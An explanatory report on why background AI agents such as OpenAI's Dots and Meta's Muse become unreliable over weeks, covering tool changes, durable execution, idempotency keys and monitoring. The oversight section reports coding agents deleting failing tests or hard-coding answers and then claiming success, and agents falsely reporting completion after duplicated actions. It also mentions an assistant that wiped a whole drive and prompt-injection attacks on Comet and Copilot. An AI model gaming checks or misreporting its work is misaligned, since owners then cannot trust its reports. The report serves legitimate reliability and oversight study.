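# Reliability of background AI agents left running for weeks

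## What a background agent is and what it depends on

A background AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to do ongoing work in other software, such as a calendar, mailbox or web browser, without a person watching each step. It starts on a schedule or when something happens, does a piece of work, and stops until the next time. By late 2026, OpenAI, Meta and Google offered one to the public for jobs like chasing refunds, monitoring an inbox or organizing a calendar.

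The owner of such an agent may set it up once and leave it alone for weeks. Almost everything the agent relies on belongs to someone else. One company may run the calendar, another the mail and a third the model, and each can change its service without telling the owner. An agent that did its job perfectly on the first day can therefore be doing it badly on the fortieth, even though nobody has changed its instructions. "Day forty" is shorthand for the agent's condition after about six weeks without close attention.

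### One run, from trigger to sleep

A run is one period of the agent's activity, from trigger to finish. The trigger may be a scheduled time or an event. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, scheduled tasks in ChatGPT Work (OpenAI's agent for longer office jobs) can act once, repeat on a schedule or after an event, or monitor something for changes. For example, OpenAI suggests using them to update a recurring meeting agenda from new messages in Slack, a workplace chat service.

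The software around the model then assembles a long text containing the owner's instructions, notes from earlier runs, whatever set off the trigger, and descriptions of the tools the agent may use. It sends this text to the model (a model call). The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to read Tuesday's calendar. If the model requests a tool, the software carries out the request (a tool call), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer. Arranging one meeting might take five or ten model calls.

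Before a run ends, the agent usually saves notes for the next one, called its stored memory. It then sleeps, so no model is running and nothing is reading the calendar. The run doesn't change the model's parameters. When the agent next wakes, it has only its instructions, the saved notes and new tool results, and any of these can be out of date even if the others are current. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* gives a fuller list of what an agent may draw on, including files the agent produced earlier. A mistake the agent writes to one of these files in week two can therefore be read back as input in week five.

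A background agent can start running again before it is assigned another job. According to Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), one of OpenAI's agents regularly reviews its information about the user, past conversations and the resources it can access, and looks for something useful to propose. These reviews are still separate runs with gaps between them.

### Tools, plugins and their faults

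A tool is a function in another program that the agent can call, such as "create event", which puts a meeting in a calendar. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable definition of its name, its parameters and the values they may take. The schema for "create event" might require a title, a start time, a list of guests and a time zone in a fixed form such as "America/New_York". The model can't see the calendar's code, so it relies on the schema and a few sentences of description to write the call.

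A plugin is a package that connects an agent to an outside service and its tools. For example, the 27 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announces plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar that let ChatGPT search a mailbox, check a schedule and update events. The plugins in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* also include skills (written instructions for a type of job), starter prompts and workflow guidance, so an update to a plugin may change the guidance given to the model as well as the functions it can call.

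Agents get many of their tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The agent's software requests the current list of tools from the server, receives their names, descriptions and schemas, and then sends its calls to the same server. A calendar company that runs its own server, for example, can change the list at any time. The agent's owner doesn't have to install anything and may never learn of the change. MCP can also supply triggers. According to OpenAI, since 29 September 2026 supported plugins have been able to use MCP events to start a task when something changes in a connected app.

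A tool can fail loudly or silently. In a loud failure, it returns an explicit error. For example, a mail service rejects a "send" call with a message that the login has expired. In a silent failure, the tool returns a well-formed result that is wrong, partial or stale. For example, the agent requests Tuesday's events and the calendar returns only the first twenty of twenty-six, without marking the list as incomplete.

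A silent failure is work that is wrong or missing while nothing reports a problem, as when the London office receives an agenda with the wrong hour on it and the agent's log shows a completed run. The term describes the work, whereas a silent fault occurs in a tool. A silent fault does not always cause a silent failure, because the agent may check the short list of events against another source and recover. A loud fault can lead to a silent failure if the agent gets the error, carries on from old notes and sends the agenda anyway. Silent failures can also happen without any tool fault, as when two people agree by phone to move the meeting and neither updates the calendar.

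### What is on sale, and what it may do unasked

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. When a dot looks for useful things to do without a request, it can only read connected sources and save private notes. It cannot send messages, change content in an app or control a browser, and the owner cannot lift these restrictions, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports from OpenAI's help pages.

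Assigned work follows looser rules. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* reports that the owner can write Custom Rules that let a dot take an action alone, make it ask first, or block the action; a few jobs, such as changing a password, always stay with the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts. Since 13 November, every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, has required a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

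Meta's Muse came out three weeks before Dots. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it keeps working after the user closes the app but asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something, and a second agent, Sentinel, has to clear everything Muse sends to the internet. By November, users could let Muse do other tasks without asking and choose how long that permission lasted, but purchases still needed approval every time, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026).

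Google's Gemini Spark works across Gmail, Docs and Sheets even when the user's device is off, and asks before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending email, according to Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI*. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install and run themselves, so its limits depend heavily on how they set it up. OpenAI runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally, using a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code), automatic review of actions and monitoring. Other agents include SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, Microsoft's Autopilot and Muse, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, which relays an estimate of 2.8 million downloads for Muse in its first two weeks.

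These permissions can change. Infobae reports that Alexander Embiricos, who runs OpenAI's product team for businesses, said in October that users had criticised the first, very conservative settings because dots constantly asked for permission, and that the company would adjust them. In OpenAI's workspace agents, the version for companies, actions that change something are set to "Always ask" by default, but for some apps the agent's builder can switch them to "Never ask", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for enterprise and business*.

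How well the rules work also depends partly on whether the model follows them. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, produced outcomes that OpenAI classed as misaligned 3% of the time, compared with 8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Tom's Guide, which reports these figures, notes that OpenAI made the tests hard on purpose, so the 3% rate doesn't predict the rate in everyday use.

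Having a person approve an agent's drafts only partly protects accuracy. The person can catch whatever looks wrong in a draft, but an agenda that omits an item because the agent never read the right document looks normal.

### An agent that arranges a weekly meeting

In an invented but ordinary case, an office manager in New York starts an agent on Thursday 1 October 2026, day 1. Its job is to read the calendars of the New York and London offices every Monday at 9:00 New York time, book their joint meeting for Tuesday at 10:00 in New York, collect agenda items from a shared document and email the agenda to everyone attending. The manager watches a trial run, finds the agenda correct, and lets the agent create events and send this one weekly email without asking, because otherwise each Monday's run would wait for someone to approve it. The agent saves a note for itself that 10:00 in New York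 is 15:00 in London.

Six Monday runs follow, on 5, 12, 19 and 26 October and 2 and 9 November (day 40). Each run depends on things that people other than the manager at least partly control.

| What the agent relies on | Who can change it | What a change might do to a Monday run |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar service | The company that runs it | "List events" starts to return only part of a busy day |
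| Mail service | The company that runs it; the recipients' IT departments | The agenda lands in a spam folder |
| Plugin or MCP server | Its publisher | "Create event" gets a new name or a new required parameter |
| Login tokens (stored codes that admit a program to an account) | The calendar and mail companies; the office's administrators | The agent can no longer open a calendar |
| Permissions and usage limits | The manager, administrators, the agent's vendor | The run stops to wait for approval, or reaches a cap |
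| Time-zone rules | Governments, and the firms that build the rules into software | The gap between the two offices changes |
| The model | The agent's vendor | The same instructions lead to different behaviour |
| Calendar entries and documents | Anyone in either office | Someone moves the meeting by hand or starts a new agenda document |

Managers can easily overestimate their control over some of these dependencies, including permissions and logins. The settings in ChatGPT govern how the agent uses an app once it has access, but they cannot grant access that the app's provider withholds or override the employer's policy, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Search Engine Journal found that dots, ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex share plugin permissions, so if the manager tightens them in ordinary ChatGPT, the change also applies to the dot. A workspace agent can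 run on each user's own account or on a separate account, for which OpenAI recommends a service account that belongs to no individual. An agent that uses the manager's personal login may stop when the manager changes jobs.

A vendor can change its terms while an agent is still running. Work by OpenAI's dots did not count toward plan allowances for the first month after launch, and the company promised usage terms after that, so an agent started on 1 October would have left the free period around day 29. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that by December, jobs a dot handed to ChatGPT Work or Codex counted toward the owner's limits, with daily caps that OpenAI did not disclose. The dot also selects which models to use, and the article mentions no way for the owner to keep it on one model.

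An outside service can also refuse to deal with agents at all, whatever instructions and permissions their owners have given them. Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace as an unauthorised agent and objected to how Muse identified itself and handled customers' credentials. Shivam reports that Meta disputed the security concerns.

### How the weekly job can go wrong

The Monday run may not happen at all because the schedule is missing, the vendor has paused the account, or the month's allowance has run out. There is then no agenda, and there may be no error either, because nothing ran that could have produced one. Owners can cause this by accident. As of December, a dot's owner could not delete a single memory, only the whole dot, according to Engadget. A reset also deletes the dot's scheduled tasks, so a manager who wanted to clear one outdated note about London time could delete the Monday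 job too. Muse, by contrast, lets its users edit what it remembers. A run that stops at an approval request nobody sees has much the same effect as one that never starts. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal the job sends at a set point. If the signal doesn't arrive, an alarm goes off.

Missed runs have occurred in practice. Meta employees who tested Muse around its launch were repeatedly logged out and found that monitoring had switched itself off without explanation, according to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, which relays reporting by Reuters. The article doesn't give the number of testers or incidents, so it is weak evidence of how often these failures happen, and another tester had Muse handle the itineraries for a three-week honeymoon. But when monitoring stops by itself, the owner is likely to find out late.

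A run can also start and then fail with an error. For example, the login token has expired, so the calendar rejects the request, and the agent stops and reports the error. If the report goes somewhere the manager looks, the manager knows that there is a problem and roughly where it is. Engineers have good tools for part of this. Durable execution, for instance, records each finished step so that a job can resume after a crash without starting over.

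The harder case is a run that finishes but produces wrong work. Britain puts its clocks back on 25 October 2026 and the United States on 1 November, so on Tuesday 27 October, 10:00 in New York is 14:00 in London instead of the usual 15:00. If the agent copies the usual London time from its saved note into the agenda, the London attendees will arrive an hour late, even though every tool did what the agent requested and the log shows no errors. Correct work can also arrive too late to be useful. According to Infobae, Embiricos recalled that an early version of a dot gave three minutes' warning of a meeting.

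The same cause can lead to any of these outcomes. Suppose the calendar login expires. If a calendar event triggers the agent, the event may never arrive, and no run starts. If the agent runs on a schedule, the first calendar call returns an error, and the run may stop there. Or the model may receive the error, fall back on last week's notes, and send eight people an agenda for a meeting that London has already moved. The outcome depends on where in the run the problem occurs and what the model does next.

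## Three views of why agents fail over weeks

Engineers and researchers give three main explanations of why an agent that works on day 1 goes wrong by day 40. The infrastructure view is that agents, like other long-running programs, fail because machines crash, connections drop, and nobody planned for recovery. The adaptation view is that agents fail mostly because models are still limited, and that better models will cope with changes that would break a fixed script. The oversight view is that nobody can foresee enough of the failures, so people have to watch agents in use and limit what the agents can do.

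Some people hold parts of more than one view. Many advocates also have a commercial interest. Temporal, Cloudflare, Diagrid and DBOS sell the kind of infrastructure they recommend, Anthropic sells models, and the sceptic Jason Gorman sells training for programmers. These interests are a reason to ask which failures each remedy does not address.

### The infrastructure view

Temporal, whose software runs long jobs for other companies, lists what can go wrong while an agent is working. The process may crash halfway through ten steps, another service may not respond in time, a person may take two days to approve something, or a tool may do its job but the confirmation may get lost. Temporal calls these "infrastructure questions, not model questions", and a more intelligent model doesn't help a program that has lost track of which steps it has finished.

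The company supports this with arithmetic. If each step works 85% of the time, ten steps in a row all work only about 20% of the time. Even a small error rate adds up over weeks. At 99% per step, six Monday runs of ten steps each would all be flawless only about 55% of the time. These figures assume that steps fail independently and that nothing repairs a failed step. They also count every kind of failure, including a model's wrong answers, and crash recovery removes only some of these failures. McAteer (2026), arguing for the adaptation side in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, uses the same arithmetic (95% per step, 20 steps, about 36%) to explain why the autonomous agents of 2023 failed, and concludes that the models were too weak.

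The infrastructure view has a better argument about what happens between runs. When an agent sleeps or its machine restarts, its database and stored schedules survive, but timers, half-finished requests and anything else held only in working memory are lost, according to Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*. If a developer schedules a Monday job with a timer in memory, the job disappears without an error at the first restart. The longer an agent runs unattended, the more restarts and software updates it has to get through.

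Schneider (2026) argues in *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution* that saving an agent's state isn't enough either. Schneider, who writes for Diagrid, examined three popular agent toolkits: LangGraph, CrewAI and Google's ADK. All three can save an agent's progress, but if the process dies, someone outside the toolkit has to notice, find the right saved job and restart it. In LangGraph and CrewAI, two recovery programs may also pick up the same job and do the work twice. With durable execution, the platform detects the failure, restarts the job and coordinates the recovery.

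### How durable execution works

Durable execution relies on a log that the platform stores apart from the program doing the work. The office's Monday job might have seven steps:

1. Read the New York calendar.
2. Read the London calendar.
3. Book the meeting.
4. Read the agenda document.
5. Have the model write the agenda.
6. Email the agenda.
7. Save notes for next week.

The platform logs each step's result when the step finishes. If the machine crashes during step 4, the platform restarts the job from the beginning on another machine. It uses the logged results for steps 1 to 3, so it doesn't read the calendars or book the meeting again, and then runs the job normally from step 4.

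The log must also include the model's answers. An ordinary program does the same thing again when given the same inputs, but a model may write a different agenda or choose a different next step. In *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models*, Pathak firmly supports the infrastructure view but points out that Temporal was designed for workflows that people write in advance. An agent decides its next step as it goes, so fitting it into such a system takes extra engineering. Pathak suggests saving the agent's state after every tool call as a compromise between lost work and storage.

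Some products leave more of the recovery work to the developer. Cloudflare lets an agent save checkpoints at chosen moments, and the developer writes the code that determines how the agent resumes from each one. Cloudflare also recommends keeping a written plan with the status of every step, because a restarted agent needs a record of what it was trying to do as well as what it has done.

The benefit depends on the job. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* (2026) describes an agent that processes 200 documents in four hours and hits an error on the next one. Without a checkpoint, it starts again from the first document. In TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, Diagrid's chief technology officer stresses the expense of repeating model calls that had already succeeded. Restarting a Monday job that takes a few minutes wastes little time or money. The office gains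 more from making sure step 3 doesn't run twice and put two meetings in everyone's calendar.

### A crash between sending and recording

The method has a gap between doing something and recording it. On Monday 12 October, step 6 might go like this:

1. At 9:04:10 the agent's software asks the mail service to send the agenda.
2. At 9:04:11 the mail service sends it to eight people.
3. At 9:04:12, before the platform has recorded the step as finished, the agent's machine crashes.
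4. After a set time without an answer, the platform restarts the job on another machine. The log contains the agenda but no record of an email, so the software sends it again.

All eight people get two copies. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes the same sequence with a payment, where the customer is charged twice. Recording the step before sending doesn't solve the problem, since a crash in between would leave a log that shows an email nobody received. Temporal's *What is idempotency?* explains that Temporal therefore promises to run each step at least once, rather than exactly once. It advises developers to make steps idempotent, meaning that running them twice has the same effect as running them once.

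Some actions are idempotent. Setting a meeting's start time to 10:00 twice leaves it at 10:00, but sending an email twice delivers two copies. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the software attaches to a request and reuses whenever it repeats that request. For 12 October, the label could combine the identifier of that day's run with the identifier of the "send" step. The mail service keeps a list of the labels it has handled. When the second request arrives with the same label, the service sends nothing and returns the original confirmation. The following Monday's run has a new identifier, so the service sends the next agenda as usual.

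The protection depends on how the developer builds the label, especially when a model writes the content. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the label from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a rounded time. If the model rewords the agenda before retrying, or the retry falls in the next time period, the label changes and the protection is lost.

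The key also works only if the receiving service checks it, and Temporal can't force a mail company to do so. If the company doesn't check, a repeated action would send the office two emails without causing an error on Temporal's platform, and the log would show one successful step.

If the service accepts no key, the agent can check the sent folder before trying again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) of Microsoft tested how well this works. Li gave nine models business tasks in a simulation of six online services, interfered with chosen requests, and compared the results with a hidden record of what had happened. The simulated mail service accepted no key, and its sent folder took two minutes to update.

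The rate of duplicate actions depended heavily on the fault. When a request had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the strongest models checked first and repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for weaker models. When the original request was still on its way, the same strong models repeated it in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates appeared in 74% of episodes.

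Li also proved that no amount of checking can fully solve the delayed case. Suppose a "send" request times out. Either the network has lost it, or it is stuck and will arrive after a delay δ. Until it arrives, the sent folder looks the same in both cases. An agent guaranteed to finish the job when the request is lost must send again within some time T. If δ is longer than T plus the folder's lag, λ, the agent sees the same evidence when the request is stuck, so it sends again then too. The original arrives later, and the recipients get the email twice.

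A better model can't solve this by reasoning, because the information it needs isn't available. If it knows the longest possible delay Δ, it can wait until Δ + λ has passed, after which an empty folder means the email is lost. But few services publish such a limit, and when Li let delays range from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour of waiting per episode worked less well than keys.

When Li changed the simulation so that every service accepted keys for its actions, agents attached them in 98% of episodes, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Automatic retries alone, in which the software around the model repeated failed requests without notifying it, lowered the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Li caused the faults on purpose, so these rates don't predict how often an office agent will send the same email twice. But they suggest that an owner should check whether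 a service accepts keys before turning on automatic retries.

### When every step succeeds with the wrong content

Durable execution can ensure that a step finishes, but not that its result is correct. On Monday 26 October, when the agent copies the outdated London time from its saved note into the agenda, all seven steps succeed and the log is complete. If the machine crashed just before sending the agenda, the platform would restore it from the log, still with the wrong time, and send it.

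Pathak accepts that retries don't help with mistakes of meaning in a tool's output, and gives the example of an agent that checks a company's software for security holes. A network fault garbles the reply from a database. The agent treats the reply as valid, reports holes that don't exist and misses real ones. Pathak blames the failure on the lack of a check on the reply, and argues that the model reasoned correctly from what it received. That is fair for a garbled reply, since a program can reject one with a missing field, but it is much harder to write a check that catches a reply with every field present and the wrong hour. Pathak's cases are composites, so they illustrate how such failures happen but can't show how common they are.

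Temporal's leading example has a similar weakness. In late 2025 a developer reportedly asked Google's coding assistant Antigravity to clear a project's cache folder, and it wiped the whole D: drive. Temporal presents this as a failure to recover, but a log of finished steps would have listed the deletion as finished. A backup or a limit on what the assistant could delete would have helped.

Retries don't help when an interface has changed either. If the calendar company has renamed "create event", every call under the old name will fail. Pathak recommends sorting errors into those worth retrying, those not worth retrying, and those that need a person. That stops the agent from wasting its allowance, but someone or something still has to find the new name.

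### The adaptation view

Supporters of the adaptation view expect an agent to adjust when a tool changes. A conventional program calls the calendar with a name and parameters that a developer wrote months ago. An agent can read the current list of tools at the start of each run and write its call to match. If "create event" now requires a meeting type, the agent can read the new parameter's description and fill it in. The programmer Steve Krouse, whom Willison (2025) quotes, reasons that because the LLM "can figure it out afresh every time", companies can change their MCP servers constantly without breaking a promise to anyone.

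Oxford researchers Marro and Torr (2025) make a similar argument about websites in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*. Older automation scripts depend on a page's exact layout and fail when it changes, whereas agents "can adapt to changes in UI elements and website structures". They cite scores on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, which rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people. Their main subject is whether large platforms can still stop competitors from connecting to them, not whether agents stay reliable for weeks. A high WebArena score also doesn't by itself show that an agent will cope when a site changes from one week to the next.

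Engineers at Anthropic add that an elaborate harness, the software around the model, can itself become a problem. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen recall that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle at once. They built resets into the harness to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this tendency, so the resets became "dead weight". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) accordingly treats deciding what to remove as part of designing a harness.

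According to jc-aiwiki's unofficial notes on Lenny's Podcast, Boris Cherny, whose team built Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, advises against rigid sequences of steps. He says that the 10–20% improvement from scaffolding often disappears with the next model, and that it is better to give the model tools and a goal and "let it figure it out".

If that's right, a fixed seven-step Monday job can itself cause failures. It will book the meeting and send the agenda even if the London office is closed that week. An agent with a goal instead of a script could see the holiday in the calendar and ask the manager what to do.

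The people who make this argument still keep some of the infrastructure. Anthropic's engineers store a durable log of events outside both the model and the harness, so that a new harness can resume from the last event after a crash. McAteer expects models to absorb most of what harnesses now do, but makes an exception for permissions, identity and trust, because a model that set its own permissions would effectively be unrestricted. Harnesses also still make a large difference to performance. McAteer cites a test in which one model's score ranged from 52 to 76 depending on the harness.

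Lane (2026) replies most directly to Krouse in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*. Lane, who writes about software interfaces, agrees that an agent will usually cope with a field renamed from "qty" to "quantity", which would break a hand-written program. But Lane thinks changes in meaning, price, usage limits or permissions do more damage with agents than with people. A person who hits an unexpected limit complains, while an agent may keep retrying, do a worse job, or quietly stop producing the result. Lane adds that the group in charge of MCP didn't rely on models to cope with changes to the protocol itself. It requires at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed.

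An agent may also read the new instructions and still not follow them. In code-writing tests, *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) found up-to-date documentation "necessary but not sufficient" after an interface changed, partly because models kept using parameters the old way.

An agent also needs a sign that something is wrong before it can adapt. It can respond to the error from a renamed tool, but not to a calendar that returns only twenty of twenty-six events without an error. Successful adaptation can even hide a problem from the owner. If a login expires and the agent falls back on old notes, the owner still gets an agenda and has no reason to renew the login, so the notes get older every week.

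### The oversight view

In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) want companies to observe agents in real time, detect failures and step in before they do harm. They think testing before release has already missed too much. Hidden text on a web page led Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract login details. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker extract sensitive files by sending the agent an email, without the user clicking on anything. An internal agent at Meta exposed user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. These are security failures, which differ from an agent slowly becoming unreliable. Their argument still partly applies, because developers can't write a test for a fault they haven't thought of.

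Some critics would rather restrict agents than watch them, for example by running them in a sandbox or taking away dangerous tools. Srikumar and Nguyen support such limits but reply that "constraints alone assume you can predict failures". Limits are probably the least disputed part of the oversight view. Diagrid's chief technology officer also wants each agent to reach only the data its task needs, and the system to cut off a misbehaving component before anyone has found the cause. But limits work better against some failures than others. If the office allows its agent to email only the eight people who attend the meeting, the agent can't send the agenda to the whole company by mistake, but it can still send those eight people the wrong meeting time.

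Srikumar and Nguyen propose more monitoring where the stakes are higher, because logging and reviewing everything would be too expensive. They contrast an agent that summarizes meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. By that standard, the office's agent would get very little monitoring. This may be sensible, since an hour's confusion in London does less harm than a wrongly refused loan, but it would leave many ordinary background agents with nobody looking closely at their work.

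Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, is more pessimistic. Programmers regularly report that their agents wrote complex software for hours or days without help, but in the cases where Gorman was reasonably sure that nobody had intervened, the agents hadn't done the work reliably. Gorman recommends mutation testing, in which a tester puts small errors into a program to see whether its tests detect them. This testing usually shows a high chance that the code is broken without the owner realizing. Some agents delete failing tests, or write the expected answers directly into the program, and then report success. Later tasks then build on the faulty work, a pattern Gorman calls "silent failing". Gorman finds no corroborated case of reliable long-running autonomy.

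Gorman doesn't say how many cases this covers, and the post is only about coding agents, whose tasks build directly on one another. The office's agent starts partly afresh each Monday, though a wrong note in its memory can also carry an error forward. The argument is also hard to disprove, because if any apparent success may be a failure that nobody has found, no owner's report of success can count against it. Someone could test it independently by comparing six weeks of agendas with the calendars and documents as they stood each Monday, and counting the mistakes.

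Other evidence suggests that agents report success when they shouldn't. In Li's simulation, they described the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. Osmani observes that models say yes too often when asked whether they have finished, and recommends writing down what counts as finished before the agent starts, then having a separate evaluator judge the work.

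Supporters of the infrastructure view reply that their logs already provide much of what oversight needs. DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* argues that a record of every model call and tool call, kept for recovery after crashes, also lets engineers trace a mistake to its cause and turn it into a new test. This works once somebody knows there was a mistake, but the log contains only the twenty events that the calendar returned, so an engineer reading it would not see that the other six were missing.

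McAteer, who takes the adaptation view, objects that human attention is the scarcest resource. A manager who has to check every agenda against both calendars might as well write the agenda. McAteer expects harnesses to become a way of deciding when an agent may interrupt a person and which decisions it can make alone. Marro and Torr concede that agents reduce human oversight. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" from 1983, which argued that people who move from doing a job to monitoring it become less able to step in when something unexpected happens. This is a problem both for leaving an agent alone for weeks and for relying on a person to watch it.

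### The questions that divide them

One bad agenda rarely shows which view is right. When London's attendees arrive an hour late on Tuesday 27 October, an infrastructure engineer can blame the lack of a check on step 5, a believer in better models can blame the model for relying on an old note, and a supporter of oversight can point out that nobody compared the agenda with the calendar. They could all be right about that failure and still disagree about where the office should spend its money, which depends on five questions of fact.

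1. How often do the things an agent relies on change? If tools, logins and rules mostly stay the same for six weeks, crashes and lost messages will account for more of the failures, and durable execution will deal with many of them. If something changes every week or two, the agent's ability to adapt matters far more.
2. Does the agent cope when a change produces an error? Krouse expects it to, while Lane expects it to manage new names but not new prices or permissions. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) identifies a case that remains untested: a tool has changed, but the agent's memory and habits still fit the old version.
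3. Does the agent notice when a result is wrong and nothing reports an error? The adaptation view needs the answer to be yes, at least most of the time. Gorman's pessimism depends on its being no.
4. How much can tests before launch reveal about day forty? If developers can list the likely changes and try them out in advance, they can fix many failures before the owner ever sees them. Srikumar and Nguyen worry most about the failures that nobody would put on the list.
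5. Does monitoring catch the remaining failures early enough, and at a price the owner will pay? If it doesn't, the safest choice is to give unattended agents only the jobs in which a few weeks of unnoticed mistakes would do little harm.

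## How often tools and plugins change

Nobody knows how often agents' tools change, because there is no complete list of the tools agents use. Researchers have measured narrower things, such as whether a server still works, whether its public listing has changed, and whether an old request still gets the same answer. Almost all of this work is about MCP servers, which researchers can find in public directories and check again later.

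### Servers that stop working

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,869 servers from Smithery, a site that hosts MCP servers, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, so the number of working servers fell by about 28%. The researchers blame the decline mainly on updates that left parts of the software incompatible with one another.

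The figure probably overstates the risk to an office. More than a quarter of the servers were already broken in week 1, which suggests that the sample included many unmaintained projects. Few agent owners would connect an agent to one. A server that is down usually returns an error, so the agent's owner has some chance of finding out.

The team also compared the first and latest versions of 515 server packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Publishers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first versions and deprecated (retired) another 22.1%, a total of 54.6%. That total doesn't give a rate for forty days, because the comparison has no fixed time period. The packages averaged 18 versions each, which one publisher might release in a month and another over a year. An installed package also keeps its old tools until someone updates it, unlike a server that the publisher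 hosts.

### Changes in the official registry

The best figure for a single month comes from Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*. The official MCP registry is a public directory where publishers list their servers, each with a description of up to 100 characters and details such as the version number. Bharti compared 120 copies of the registry saved between 30 April and 28 July 2026, as it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966.

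Within 30 days, 11.9% of the records had changed in some way, and the share was similar in three separate 30-day periods (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%). By 60 days it was 16.3%, so the share at day 40 should be between 12% and 16%. Only 3.3% of servers got a new description within 30 days.

Three-quarters of the records never changed in 89 days, while the busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. New servers changed more often than old ones. In a group that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, changes fell from 20 to 7 a day per 1,000 servers. An owner who waits a couple of months before connecting an agent to a new server would avoid some of these changes.

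### Why the daily rate is misleading

On a typical day, 1.47% of the records changed. Bharti found that 11.9% had changed after 30 days and 19% after 89 days. Compounding the daily rate overestimates both shares. It gives about 35.8% (1 − 0.9853³⁰) after 30 days, three times the measured share, and 73% after 89 days, nearly four times the measured share.

The calculation is wrong because it assumes that every server is equally likely to change each day, regardless of its past changes. Suppose 1,000 servers have about 15 changes a day, or 440 in 30 days. If the changes fell on servers at random, about 358 servers would change at least once, some of them more than once. If the share of servers that changed matched Bharti's measurement, only 119 would change, with an average of nearly four changes each.

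Most servers will probably stay as they are, and a few will change repeatedly, so the compounded figure of about a one-in-three chance of changing in a month doesn't describe a typical server. An agent's owner who checked every server equally often would waste effort on the stable ones, but Bharti also found that checking only servers with a history of changes misses many others, especially new ones.

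### An agent with ten servers

The chance of a change grows with the number of servers an agent depends on. Suppose an agent uses ten servers, each with an 11.9% chance of a changed record within 30 days. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.881¹⁰, or about 72%. With three servers, for a calendar, a mailbox and documents, it would be about 32%.

The changes aren't independent. One publisher may update several servers on the same day, and servers built with the same library may all need a new release when that library changes. The ten busiest publishers in Bharti's data accounted for 17.7% of all changes. When changes cluster like this, the chance that at least one of the ten servers changes is lower than 72%, but an affected owner is more likely to face several changes at once. The average is still about 1.2 changed records per month.

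The choice of servers has an even larger effect. Among the oldest servers in the registry, 31.2% of those that had changed before 29 June changed in the following month, compared with 4.4% of those that hadn't. At these rates, the chance of at least one change that month would be about 98% with ten servers that had changed before and about 36% with ten that hadn't.

A changed record also doesn't mean the tools behave differently. The publisher of a calendar server may have corrected a spelling mistake in the description or raised the version number after a small repair. Conversely, "list events" could start returning only twenty events without any change to the record, and Bharti's data would count the server as unchanged.

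### Different answers from the same version

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, called 59 tools on 16 public servers to find out whether the tools' behavior changed over time. They pinned each server to a fixed version so that it wouldn't update. They recorded the tools' answers to a set of test calls, then repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools (11.9%) gave answers that differed by more than their normal variation. Bharti's figure is also 11.9%, but the match is a coincidence.

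Three of the seven were weather tools, whose answers should change. A fourth recommended pages from the documentation of Amazon's cloud service, AWS. On a scale from 0 for identical answers to 1 for completely different ones, its answers scored 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 by day 55. Two other tools on the same server didn't change. The researchers attribute the change to the online service behind the tool, which the server's version number doesn't control. There may be good reasons to recommend new pages, so the change isn't necessarily a fault, but an agent that relied on the old recommendations would have received no warning.

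The error messages of the last three tools changed form after the researchers reinstalled some servers at the same version numbers. The servers depended on a library for checking inputs and accepted a wide range of its versions. A model could probably still understand the new messages, but a script that looks for an exact phrase could fail.

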